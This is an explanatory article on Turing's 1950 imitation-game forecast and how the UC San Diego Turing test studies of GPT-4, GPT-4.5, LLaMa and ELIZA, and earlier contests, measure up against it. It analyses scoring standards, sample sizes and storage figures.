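# The UC San Diego Turing test studies and Turing's 1950 prediction

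## What Turing predicted and how to score it

The Turing test is a text-only game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, calling it the imitation game, and in the same paper he predicted how well computers would play it about fifty years later. Starting in 2023, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran controlled versions of the game on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their main study appeared online in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Whether such results support Turing's prediction depends on its exact wording, which popular accounts often confuse with the rules of the test.

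### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game for three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. They all communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices.

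Turing then put a machine in the man's place. The interrogator must now tell the machine from the human, and the machine tries to mislead. Turing called the two hidden players "witnesses", a word that later experimenters kept. The questions can cover almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. The delay and the error help the machine pass as human, because fast, faultless arithmetic would expose it at once.

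Scholars disagree about whether the machine has to imitate a woman or a human being of either sex. If it simply takes over the man's part, its opponent is still a woman, and it has to pass as a woman too. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, calls this the literal reading and the other the standard reading. The philosopher Jack Copeland defends the standard reading in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper. He notes that Turing gives the human part to a man later in the paper, and that in 1952 Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. Jones and Bergen followed the standard reading, as most experimenters have.

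The game with both witnesses present is a three-party test. Many experimenters have run a simpler two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine.

### The forecast, clause by clause

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well enough that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

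Fifty years from 1950 is 2000, and Turing wrote later in the paper that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. He predicted what would be possible, so a contest full of weak programs in 2000 counts against him only to the extent that nobody could have built a better one.

The storage figure is in binary digits, so 10⁹ comes to 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 digits, or about 20 kilobytes, so the machine Turing predicted would have about six thousand times as much storage. He based the number on estimates of the brain's capacity, which then ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the low end, thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, and said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10⁹.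 He noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that. He expected programming to be the harder problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and at that rate sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10⁹ digits. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a simpler "child" machine and teaching it. Large language models need far more memory than 125 megabytes, so a success by one of them would not fulfil the storage clause of the prediction, even if it fulfilled the others.

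Turing did not define the "average interrogator" in 1950. Two years later he said that the judges should not be experts on machines, which suggests that he meant ordinary people. If so, a chatbot specialist who identifies the machine every time would not refute his prediction. An average also allows some interrogators to do much better than others.

Turing gave no reason for choosing five minutes and did not say whether the limit covers one witness or both. If it covers both, each witness gets perhaps half of the interrogator's attention, so the interpretation substantially affects how hard the machine's task is.

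The 70 per cent is a ceiling on the interrogator's accuracy. Turing expected interrogators to do better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, but still to be wrong in at least three games out of ten.

Turing made a related forecast almost directly afterwards. He believed that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast concerns how people talk about machines in general, which an imitation test doesn't measure. A survey is well suited to finding out whether people say that machines think, although Turing opened the paper by calling it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

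### Three standards for a pass

Turing's forecast does not establish when a machine has passed the test. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing set no duration or number of games for the test itself, and that scholars still argue over how to score it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings that Turing fixed only for his forecast. On that view, the forecast could be wrong even if the test is a good one, and a machine could fulfil the forecast without passing a stricter version of the test.

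Some writers count a machine as passing if interrogators identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, the figure in Turing's forecast. Others, including Jones and Bergen and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, require that interrogators do no better than chance. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber argues that Turing meant the machine to be indistinguishable from a person in open-ended conversation, and that the forecast describes something much easier.

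The last standard compares the machine's results with those of the original game between a man and a woman. After introducing the machine, Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in that game. Copeland takes this as the scoring rule, so the machine does well enough if interrogators are no more accurate with it than they are with the man. This standard has the best claim to be Turing's own, since he offered that question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" and never attached the 70 per cent figure to it. It is also the least convenient, because someone has to run the man-and-woman game before there is a number to compare the machine against. If interrogators caught the men 80 per cent of the time, a machine caught equally often would pass by this standard but fall short of the forecast.

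Experimenters who run three-party tests usually report the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Every game ends in either a correct identification or a win for the machine, so the interrogators' accuracy and the machine's win rate add up to 100 per cent. If interrogators are right in 70 of 100 games, the machine's win rate is 30 per cent.

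| Standard | Interrogator accuracy, at most | Machine's win rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Chance | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Man-and-woman game | the accuracy reached in that game | the man's win rate in that game |

A win rate can also go above 50 per cent, if interrogators find the machine more convincing than the real person.

That calculation does not carry over to two-party tests. Their results are usually reported as a pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators judge a witness human, but accuracy also depends on how interrogators judge the human witnesses. Suppose interrogators meet 100 machines and 100 people, and take 30 of the machines for human. If they recognise every person, they are right 170 times in 200, or 85 per cent. If they also take 30 of the people for machines, they are right 140 times, or 70 per cent.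 The machines' pass rate is 30 per cent in both cases, but only the second meets the forecast if all the verdicts are counted.

### The remark of 1952

Turing later gave a much longer estimate. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it.

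The game had changed by then. A jury replaced the lone interrogator, and each juror questioned one hidden player at a time, in what would now be called a two-party test. The jurors had to judge repeatedly, sometimes with a real man as the hidden player, and the machine passed if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. They could ask anything, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing saw a risk that jurors afraid of embarrassment would say "machine" every time without thinking.

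Proudfoot and Copeland both hold that the 1952 estimate is about passing the test and the 1950 forecast is about a lesser milestone on the way. They are probably right, though the freedom to ask anything cannot be the whole difference, since the interrogator of 1950 already had nearly as much. The 1952 version also has no five-minute limit or 70 per cent allowance. "Considerable proportion" is too vague to show how much harder Turing thought the new version was, and he may also have grown more cautious in two years. Either way, the 1952 remark gives no reason to move the date of the 1950 forecast, which has its own conditions.

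### How people scored the forecast before language models

Shieber suggests that, on a generous view, Turing's forecast came true decades early with ELIZA, a chatbot written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back. It followed simple rules, swapping the pronouns in the user's sentence and returning it as a question, so that a complaint about "my mother" came back as a question about "your mother". Occasionally it used a stock phrase. Some people found it extremely convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply, which is that these people were not trying to catch ELIZA out, whereas an interrogator in the imitation game knows that one of the witnesses is a machine.

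Programs did badly against judges who knew they might be talking to one. The main venue was the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991. Its early rules limited the topic and tenor of the conversation, and Shieber, who served as a referee, called them "quite problematic" in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The 2000 contest, held at Dartmouth College, fell on the target date of Turing's forecast. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), in the newspaper *The Dartmouth*, reported that judges talked to six programs and four people, and were 91 per cent accurate after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked well. At least one judge mistook three of the four humans for computers, so some of the errors did not involve a program passing as human.

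James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who coordinated the contest, judged the forecast disconfirmed. The accuracy of 91 per cent was far above the predicted 70. The entrants were mostly hobby programs built to win a small prize, and their failure alone can't refute a forecast about what would be possible. But Moor also saw no serious competitor from AI research on the horizon, and together with the contest results, this makes his verdict on the year 2000 seem safe. The gap later narrowed, with the best program at the 2008 contest fooling 3 of 12 judges, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*.

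In June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy, had become the first computer program to pass the test, by convincing 33 per cent of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The organisers counted a machine as passing if judges took it for human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations. Much of the program's success came from the character. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

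In HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken a forecast for a scoring rule. He argued that Turing expected a program to fool 30 per cent of judges by 2000 but did not expect one to pass until at least 2050, so Turing cannot have thought that fooling 30 per cent was a pass. The later date comes from the 1952 remark, but the 1950 paper alone supports Copeland's main point, since nothing in it makes 70 per cent accuracy the criterion. Copeland did grant that the forecast seemed to be coming true, a few years late.

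Each judge questioned a human and a machine within the same five minutes, and one judge told Shieber that this left time for only four or five rounds with each. Turing's wording arguably permits that. The small size of the trial is a worse problem. The 33 per cent figure came from ten of 30 judges, and if one of those ten had decided differently, it would have been exactly 30 per cent, which was not enough under the organisers' rule. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the program's true rate could have been well below the threshold or at the level of chance. Estimating a rate near 30 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 320 games.

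## The two-party tests of GPT-4, 2023 to 2025

Cameron Jones earned his doctorate in cognitive science at UC San Diego in 2025, and Benjamin Bergen is a professor of cognitive science there, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. They began with two-party tests, which are easier to run because a game against a machine needs only one person online. They mainly tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

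### The public game of 2023

Jones and Bergen put the game on a public website and recruited players through social media. The software paired each visitor at random with another person or with a machine. When two people were paired, one became the interrogator and the other a witness, who tried to convince the interrogator that he or she was human. A game lasted at most five minutes, and the interrogator could give a verdict sooner. The software delayed the machines' replies to imitate typing, since instant answers would have exposed them.

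Jones and Bergen (2024) report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that 1,979 people played 6,845 games. The researchers dropped 2,104 games in which the interrogator had met a machine in each of the previous three rounds, because these interrogators had come to expect machines. They dropped another 11 because the interrogator knew the witness personally. That left 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses.

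The researchers tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, with ELIZA as a baseline. The best, GPT-4 with a persona prompt codenamed Dragon, had a pass rate of 49.7 per cent over 855 games. The best version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reached 20 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and human witnesses 66 per cent. GPT-4 reached 6 per cent with the worst prompt, so the pass rate depended on the prompt as well as the model.

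Under the Dragon prompt, GPT-4 played a young, sassy person who had heard about the game on TikTok, knew little and was bad at maths. It typed short lower-case messages with spelling mistakes. Critics have compared the character to Eugene Goostman. Small changes made a large difference to the pass rate, which was 35 per cent when Jones and Bergen asked for fewer mistakes and 30 per cent when they made the model's choice of words slightly less random.

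In their first preprint, posted in October 2023 under the same title, Jones and Bergen reported a best pass rate for GPT-4 of only 41 per cent, over 79 games with a prompt called Sierra. The full sample was 652 players and 1,405 games. They went on collecting games and adding prompts, including Dragon, a light edit of Sierra that told the model to be less informal. Sierra's pass rate slipped to 39 per cent with more games, so the rise in the best rate to 49.7 per cent came from a better prompt.

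Dragon also faced less experienced interrogators. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators became more accurate with practice, and 709 of Dragon's 855 games were the interrogator's first, compared with 39 of ELIZA's 171. In first games alone, Dragon's pass rate was 51 per cent, and that of a prompt called November, which had scored 31 per cent overall, was 43 per cent. Counting only first games reduces Dragon's lead over November from 19 points to 8. Dragon's lead over ELIZA grows, because ELIZA fooled only 15 per cent of first-time interrogators.

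The players were unpaid volunteers, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. This probably lowered the human pass rate and may have helped the machines, since some interrogators thought a witness who acted like a machine was a person joking. Jones and Bergen called the results ambiguous and planned a more controlled experiment.

### The preregistered experiment of 2024

For the second experiment, the researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data and used a single prompt, a lightly adapted version of Dragon. This removed the worry that they had tried many prompts and picked the one that happened to score best.

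In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses, and each of the other four questioned one kind of witness, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Everyone played one game of up to five minutes, for about 100 games per kind of witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and the humans in 67 per cent.

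Jones and Bergen's first hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance at detecting GPT-4. A bad experiment could produce the same result. If the interrogators had ignored the conversations and tossed coins, every witness would have had a pass rate of about 50 per cent. With only a handful of games, almost any pass rate would be statistically compatible with 50 per cent. Including ELIZA helped check for both problems. Interrogators who were paying attention should have been able to identify such a crude program, and they did so in 78 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen had decided that GPT-4 would count as passing only if ELIZA scored significantly below 50 per cent and GPT-4 did not.

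ELIZA's failure shows that the experiment could detect a large difference, but it might have missed a smaller one. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-4's pass rate ran from 44 to 63 per cent. If its true rate had been 40 per cent, the result from a sample of 100 games would have been significantly below 50 per cent only about half the time.

The paper's title also overstates its results. Interrogators judged humans to be human significantly more often than GPT-4, 67 per cent of the time compared with 54 per cent, so as a group they could tell the two apart to a slight degree. GPT-4 did meet the criterion that Jones and Bergen had set, a pass rate statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent.

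GPT-3.5 did unexpectedly well. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat it, but they found no significant difference between the two. In the public game, GPT-3.5 had passed only 14 per cent of the time with the Dragon prompt, although that figure comes from 28 games. The two experiments had different players and may have used different versions of the model, so it is unclear why its pass rate rose.

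Most interrogators did not press the witnesses hard. The most common approach was small talk, used in 36 per cent of games. Of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, 43 per cent concerned style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10 per cent concerned knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent of the time, which might mean that such questions work or that better interrogators ask them. People who said they knew more about language models did no better than the rest, although they had done better in the public game. Because the interrogators were ordinary people behaving as they chose, the results are suited to testing a forecast about an average interrogator, but they are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would fare against a determined one.

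### The replication with GPT-4o

The 2025 conference version of the paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues, adds a replication with undergraduates. The replication used the same prompt with GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. GPT-4o had a pass rate of 77 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the human witnesses.

*Judging the Judges*, a companion paper by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, reports that the 111 students took part for course credit and played 616 games, 395 of them against machines. Those machines included ELIZA and GPT-4o with nine different prompts. Even if all 395 games had used the winning prompt, a six-point lead over the humans could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the students found GPT-4o about as convincing as they found each other. The rise from 54 to 77 per cent could come from the newer model or the different interrogators, since both changed at once.

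The researchers also became more careful about their claims. In 2024 they called the Prolific results the first robust demonstration that a machine passes a two-party test. In 2025 they qualified that claim with the words "on some interpretations".

### Judging from transcripts

Turing valued the interrogator's freedom to choose questions and follow up on the answers. To find out how much this freedom helps, Rathi and colleagues ran a displaced test, in which people who had not taken part in the conversations read the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. Fifty students read 50 transcripts each. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the original interrogators, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by the same team, readers had done 16 points worse than interrogators, but the two groups came from different populations.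 The new comparison is more reliable because both groups were students.

The readers judged GPT-4o with the Dragon persona to be human 84 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the real humans. When the prompt merely told GPT-4o to persuade the interrogator that it was human, the figure fell to 30 per cent. The readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time, so they did not believe everything they read.

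In an inverted test, a machine judges whether the witnesses are human. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts, and it called 81 per cent of the witnesses human. It correctly identified 92 per cent of the humans but only 25 per cent of the machines, and it judged its own Dragon persona to be human 95 per cent of the time.

### "Human or Not?"

In spring 2023, before the UC San Diego experiments, the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran a much larger two-party game. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or with one of several language models, including GPT-4, and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a machine. Players were right in 68 per cent of games overall, 60 per cent when the partner was a machine and 73 per cent when it was a person.

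Jannai and colleagues compared the 68 per cent with Turing's 70, but noted that he had allowed five minutes. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, and usually sent four or five messages each. They had no fixed roles, so they could question their partner or try to show that they were human, and many imitated a machine for fun. The study also had no simple baseline, such as ELIZA, to show whether players were paying attention.

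Jones and Bergen later tried one of the company's prompts with GPT-4 in their own public game. It passed only 21 per cent of the time, about half the rate at which the machines had fooled players in "Human or Not?". They had only 43 games with that prompt, but the drop suggests that two-minute chats make the machines seem better at passing as human than they are.

### What a two-party test cannot show

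Interrogators who see only one witness differ in how humanlike it must seem before they call it human. One who suspects everyone will give any machine a pass rate of zero, and one who calls every witness human will give it 100 per cent, however badly it imitates people. GPT-4o leaned towards calling witnesses human when it judged the transcripts. A pass rate therefore depends partly on how readily interrogators believe a witness is human, and it can change with people's expectations of AI even if the machine stays the same.

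The human pass rate partly corrects for this, because interrogators apply their suspicions to people too. But the comparison is still between separate conversations, usually with different interrogators. A person might find both GPT-4 and a human plausible when meeting them separately, yet immediately tell them apart when reading their answers to the same question side by side. A three-party test, which Jones and Bergen ran next, allows that comparison and makes the interrogator choose which witness is human.

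Turing's forecast is about the game with both witnesses present, so a two-party test can support it only indirectly.

### The score against Turing's 70 per cent

The fairest way to score a two-party test against Turing's prediction is to average the interrogators' accuracy on machines and on humans, as if they had met equal numbers of each. In the 2024 experiment, they correctly identified GPT-4 in 46 per cent of games and humans in 67 per cent, for an average accuracy of 56.5 per cent.

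| Experiment | Machine | Machine judged human | Humans judged human | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", 2023 | several models | 40% | 73% | 66.5% |
| Public game, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 58% |
| Public game, 2023 | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 72% |
| Prolific, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% |
| Prolific, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 58.5% |
| Prolific, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 72.5% |
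| Students, 2025 | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 47% |

By this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well within Turing's limit, and ELIZA is just outside it. Jones and Bergen reached the same conclusion about GPT-4 with a simpler test, which was whether interrogators were wrong in at least 30 per cent of the games with machines. They added that GPT-4 succeeded two decades later than Turing had predicted and was several orders of magnitude larger than he had expected.

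ELIZA's near miss shows how lenient the threshold is when interrogators often mistake people for machines. In the first preprint, ELIZA passed 27 per cent of the time and humans 63 per cent, which gives the interrogators an average accuracy of 68 per cent. With those early results, from only 60 games, ELIZA would have met the 70 per cent threshold against interrogators who knew they might be talking to a machine.

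The same weakness affects "Human or Not?". If its players had recognised more than 80 per cent of the humans, their average accuracy would have exceeded 70 per cent, and they quite possibly would have done so if fewer people had been imitating machines. The weakness matters much less for GPT-4's result in 2024, because interrogators identified it as a machine so rarely that they would have had to recognise more than 94 per cent of the humans to exceed Turing's 70 per cent limit, and they recognised 67 per cent.

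## The three-party tests of 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two three-party experiments with a five-minute limit, one with students and one with paid online workers. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a third experiment with a 15-minute limit.

### How a game worked

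The interrogator saw two conversations side by side and knew that one witness was a person and the other an AI. The interrogator wrote first in both conversations. Players could send only one message at a time, of at most 300 characters, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. The software delayed each of the AI's replies, and the delay was longer if the reply or the message before it was longer. When the five minutes ran out, or earlier if ready, the interrogator picked the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason.

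The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation. A typical interrogator therefore saw only about four replies from each witness. The five-minute limit covered both conversations together, the reading of Turing's rule that favours the machine.

Jones and Bergen first recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (mean age 21), who took part for course credit. They then repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers (mean age 39). Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, and was not told after a round whether the verdict was right. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games, 447 among undergraduates and 576 among Prolific workers.

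### The six machine witnesses

The researchers chose their main witnesses in an exploratory study on their public website, where they tried seven language models and five prompts. The best models were GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download. The best prompt was a persona prompt. The 1,023 games came after that choice, so chance successes in the exploratory study could not have inflated the results. The results still describe models and a prompt selected for performing well, and an arbitrary prompt would probably do worse.

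The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture well and used slang. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with and without this persona. Even without it, the prompt explained that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the instructions given to human players, a description of the interface, recent news, and local details such as the psychology courses on offer that term.

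The other two witnesses were ELIZA, which again served as a check that interrogators were paying attention, and GPT-4o without a persona. The missing persona makes GPT-4o's result a poor guide to what older models could do. In the earlier two-party test on students, with a different persona from the one used here, GPT-4o had been about as convincing as the human witnesses.

Over four rounds, each interrogator was scheduled to question GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without the persona, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. Each witness with a persona therefore played about twice as many games as each of the others.

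### Win rates

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
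| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

Jones and Bergen give the last overall figure as 21 per cent.

The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to LLaMa's. Without it, the two models did about equally well, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's account of the study, is that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires.

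*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused the same transcripts and found that the persona misleads some automatic judges too. It left out the shortest dialogues and kept 557 pairs, each with one human and one machine witness. The original interrogators had picked the human in 68.5 per cent of the pairs where the machine had no persona and 39.9 per cent of those where it had one. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 95.8 per cent of the pairs without a persona and 59.0 per cent of those with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89.4 per cent of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. The machines' messages therefore still differed measurably from human ones, in ways that the interrogators did not notice or did not use.

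Undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers against all six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have used what they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or knowledge of places to eat on campus. The gap was largest for LLaMa. Among Prolific workers, it won most of its games with the persona and came close to doing so without it, but among undergraduates it won less than half in both versions.

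### Below chance, at chance and above it

Jones and Bergen preregistered the same main hypothesis as in 2024, that interrogators would do no better than chance, this time against the two models with a persona. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50 per cent in both groups, but the win rates of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona were not, so both models met the criterion.

A stronger hypothesis was that interrogators would choose the machine over the real person significantly more than half the time. The results supported this for GPT-4.5 with the persona among both undergraduates and Prolific workers, but for LLaMa with the persona only among Prolific workers.

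As in 2024, small samples make the first hypothesis easier to satisfy. Without the persona, both models failed it among undergraduates, but neither was significantly below chance among Prolific workers. GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of its 76 games against Prolific workers. The same percentage in twice as many games would have been significantly below chance.

LLaMa's pass among undergraduates has a similar weakness. Its win rate of 45 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the students may well have been somewhat better than chance at spotting it. Jones and Bergen report a probability of 0.08 for this result under chance, while an ordinary one-sided test on their counts gives about 0.17. Both values are above the usual 0.05 cut-off, so the discrepancy doesn't change the outcome.

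GPT-4.5's result is much firmer, since a small sample makes it harder to show that a win rate is above 50 per cent. Careless interrogators can't fully explain a win rate of 73 per cent, because random guessing would move the rate towards 50.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. The two witnesses were therefore not strictly indistinguishable, since reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that one of two real people might regularly win the same contest. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The problem does not affect Turing's forecast, which only sets an upper limit on how often interrogators identify the machine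 correctly.

### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes might give interrogators too little time, Jones and Bergen raised the limit to 15 minutes in the third experiment and stopped interrogators from finishing early. This experiment was also registered in advance. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games. Each person was due to play two rounds as interrogator and two as witness. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

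GPT-4.5 was no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025, weeks after the preprint, that it would remove the model from its API, and it did so in July. Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, which they judged the closest substitute, and kept the same persona prompt.

| Machine witness | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 of 150 | 59.3% |
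| LLaMa with persona | 84 of 151 | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 16.8% |

Both language models again met the criterion of not being significantly below chance, and interrogators again recognised ELIZA. GPT-5's win rate was above chance, a difference Jones and Bergen call marginally significant after correcting for multiple tests. LLaMa's was not significantly above chance.

Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute experiment to 56 per cent in the 15-minute one, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Neither drop is statistically significant by itself, and the two experiments used different people, but both drops are in the direction one would expect if time helps interrogators. LLaMa's overall win rate was 56 per cent in both experiments because the five-minute figure also includes undergraduates, who did not take part in the 15-minute experiment.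 The fall from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent to GPT-5's 59 per cent is harder to interpret, since the model changed along with the time limit.

Evidence from within the experiments is mixed on whether longer conversations improve accuracy. In the five-minute games, interrogators who talked longer were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA. But they chose when to stop, so the longer games may have been the ones they found difficult. In the 15-minute games, where everyone had the same time, exchanging more messages made no detectable difference to accuracy.

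Other researchers can't easily repeat the OpenAI half of this work. In July 2026, two months after the journal paper appeared, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-5 used in the replication. Anyone with enough hardware can still run LLaMa.

### Accuracy against Turing's 70 per cent

Subtracting each win rate from 100 per cent gives the interrogators' accuracy, which must be 70 per cent or lower to meet the forecast.

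| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 30.8% | 24.5% | 27.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 40.7% |
| LLaMa with persona | 54.6% | 35.3% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| LLaMa without persona | 73.6% | 52.9% | 61.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72.3% | 57.9% | 64.5% | not tested |
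| ELIZA | 81.7% | 72.6% | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83.3% | 74.6% | 78.4% | not tested |

Every model with a persona meets the forecast in every group by at least 15 percentage points, which is too large a margin for sampling error to explain. For GPT-4.5, the 95 per cent interval for overall accuracy is 22 to 33 per cent.

Without the persona, whether the models meet the forecast depends on who counts as the average interrogator. Both meet it overall and among Prolific workers, but miss it among undergraduates. Two more wins among undergraduates would have been enough for either model, so these misses are well within sampling error. Jones and Bergen found that age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy in the five-minute experiments, so they offer no obvious way to adjust the two samples to represent people in general.

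ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, again came close to the threshold, this time among Prolific workers. It won 20 of 73 games, for an interrogator accuracy of 72.6 per cent, and would have met Turing's forecast for the year 2000 with 22 wins. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy is 61 to 82 per cent, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits percentages from small samples. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for a three-party game about imitating one particular person.

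A program that imitates people badly can still come near the 70 per cent threshold if enough interrogators are inattentive or have mistaken ideas about AI. If some interrogators always recognised the machine and the rest guessed at random, accuracy would fall to 70 per cent when 60 per cent of them were guessing. ELIZA's 72.6 per cent would require about 55 per cent to be guessing. The real interrogators did not divide so neatly, and some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Still, accuracy just under 70 per cent is weak evidence that a program imitates people well.

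The threshold is strict enough that ELIZA does not always come close to it. ELIZA's interval runs from just over 70 to 89 per cent among undergraduates, but from 74 to 89 per cent in the 15-minute games, where it clearly missed.

### Storage

Turing's storage figure was 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce replies. The storage they take depends on how many bits the computer uses for each one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running the model with 16-bit numbers and with a compressed format that uses 8 bits for most of the calculation.

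| Bits per parameter | Total bits | Storage | Multiple of Turing's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 × 10¹² | 405 gigabytes | 3,240 |
| 16 | 6.5 × 10¹² | 810 gigabytes | 6,480 |

The smaller figure more closely describes the model the interrogators faced. Jones and Bergen ran LLaMa on the "Turbo" service of Together AI, a company that hosts models for others. Together AI's *Llama 3.1* (2024) says that this service used the 8-bit format.

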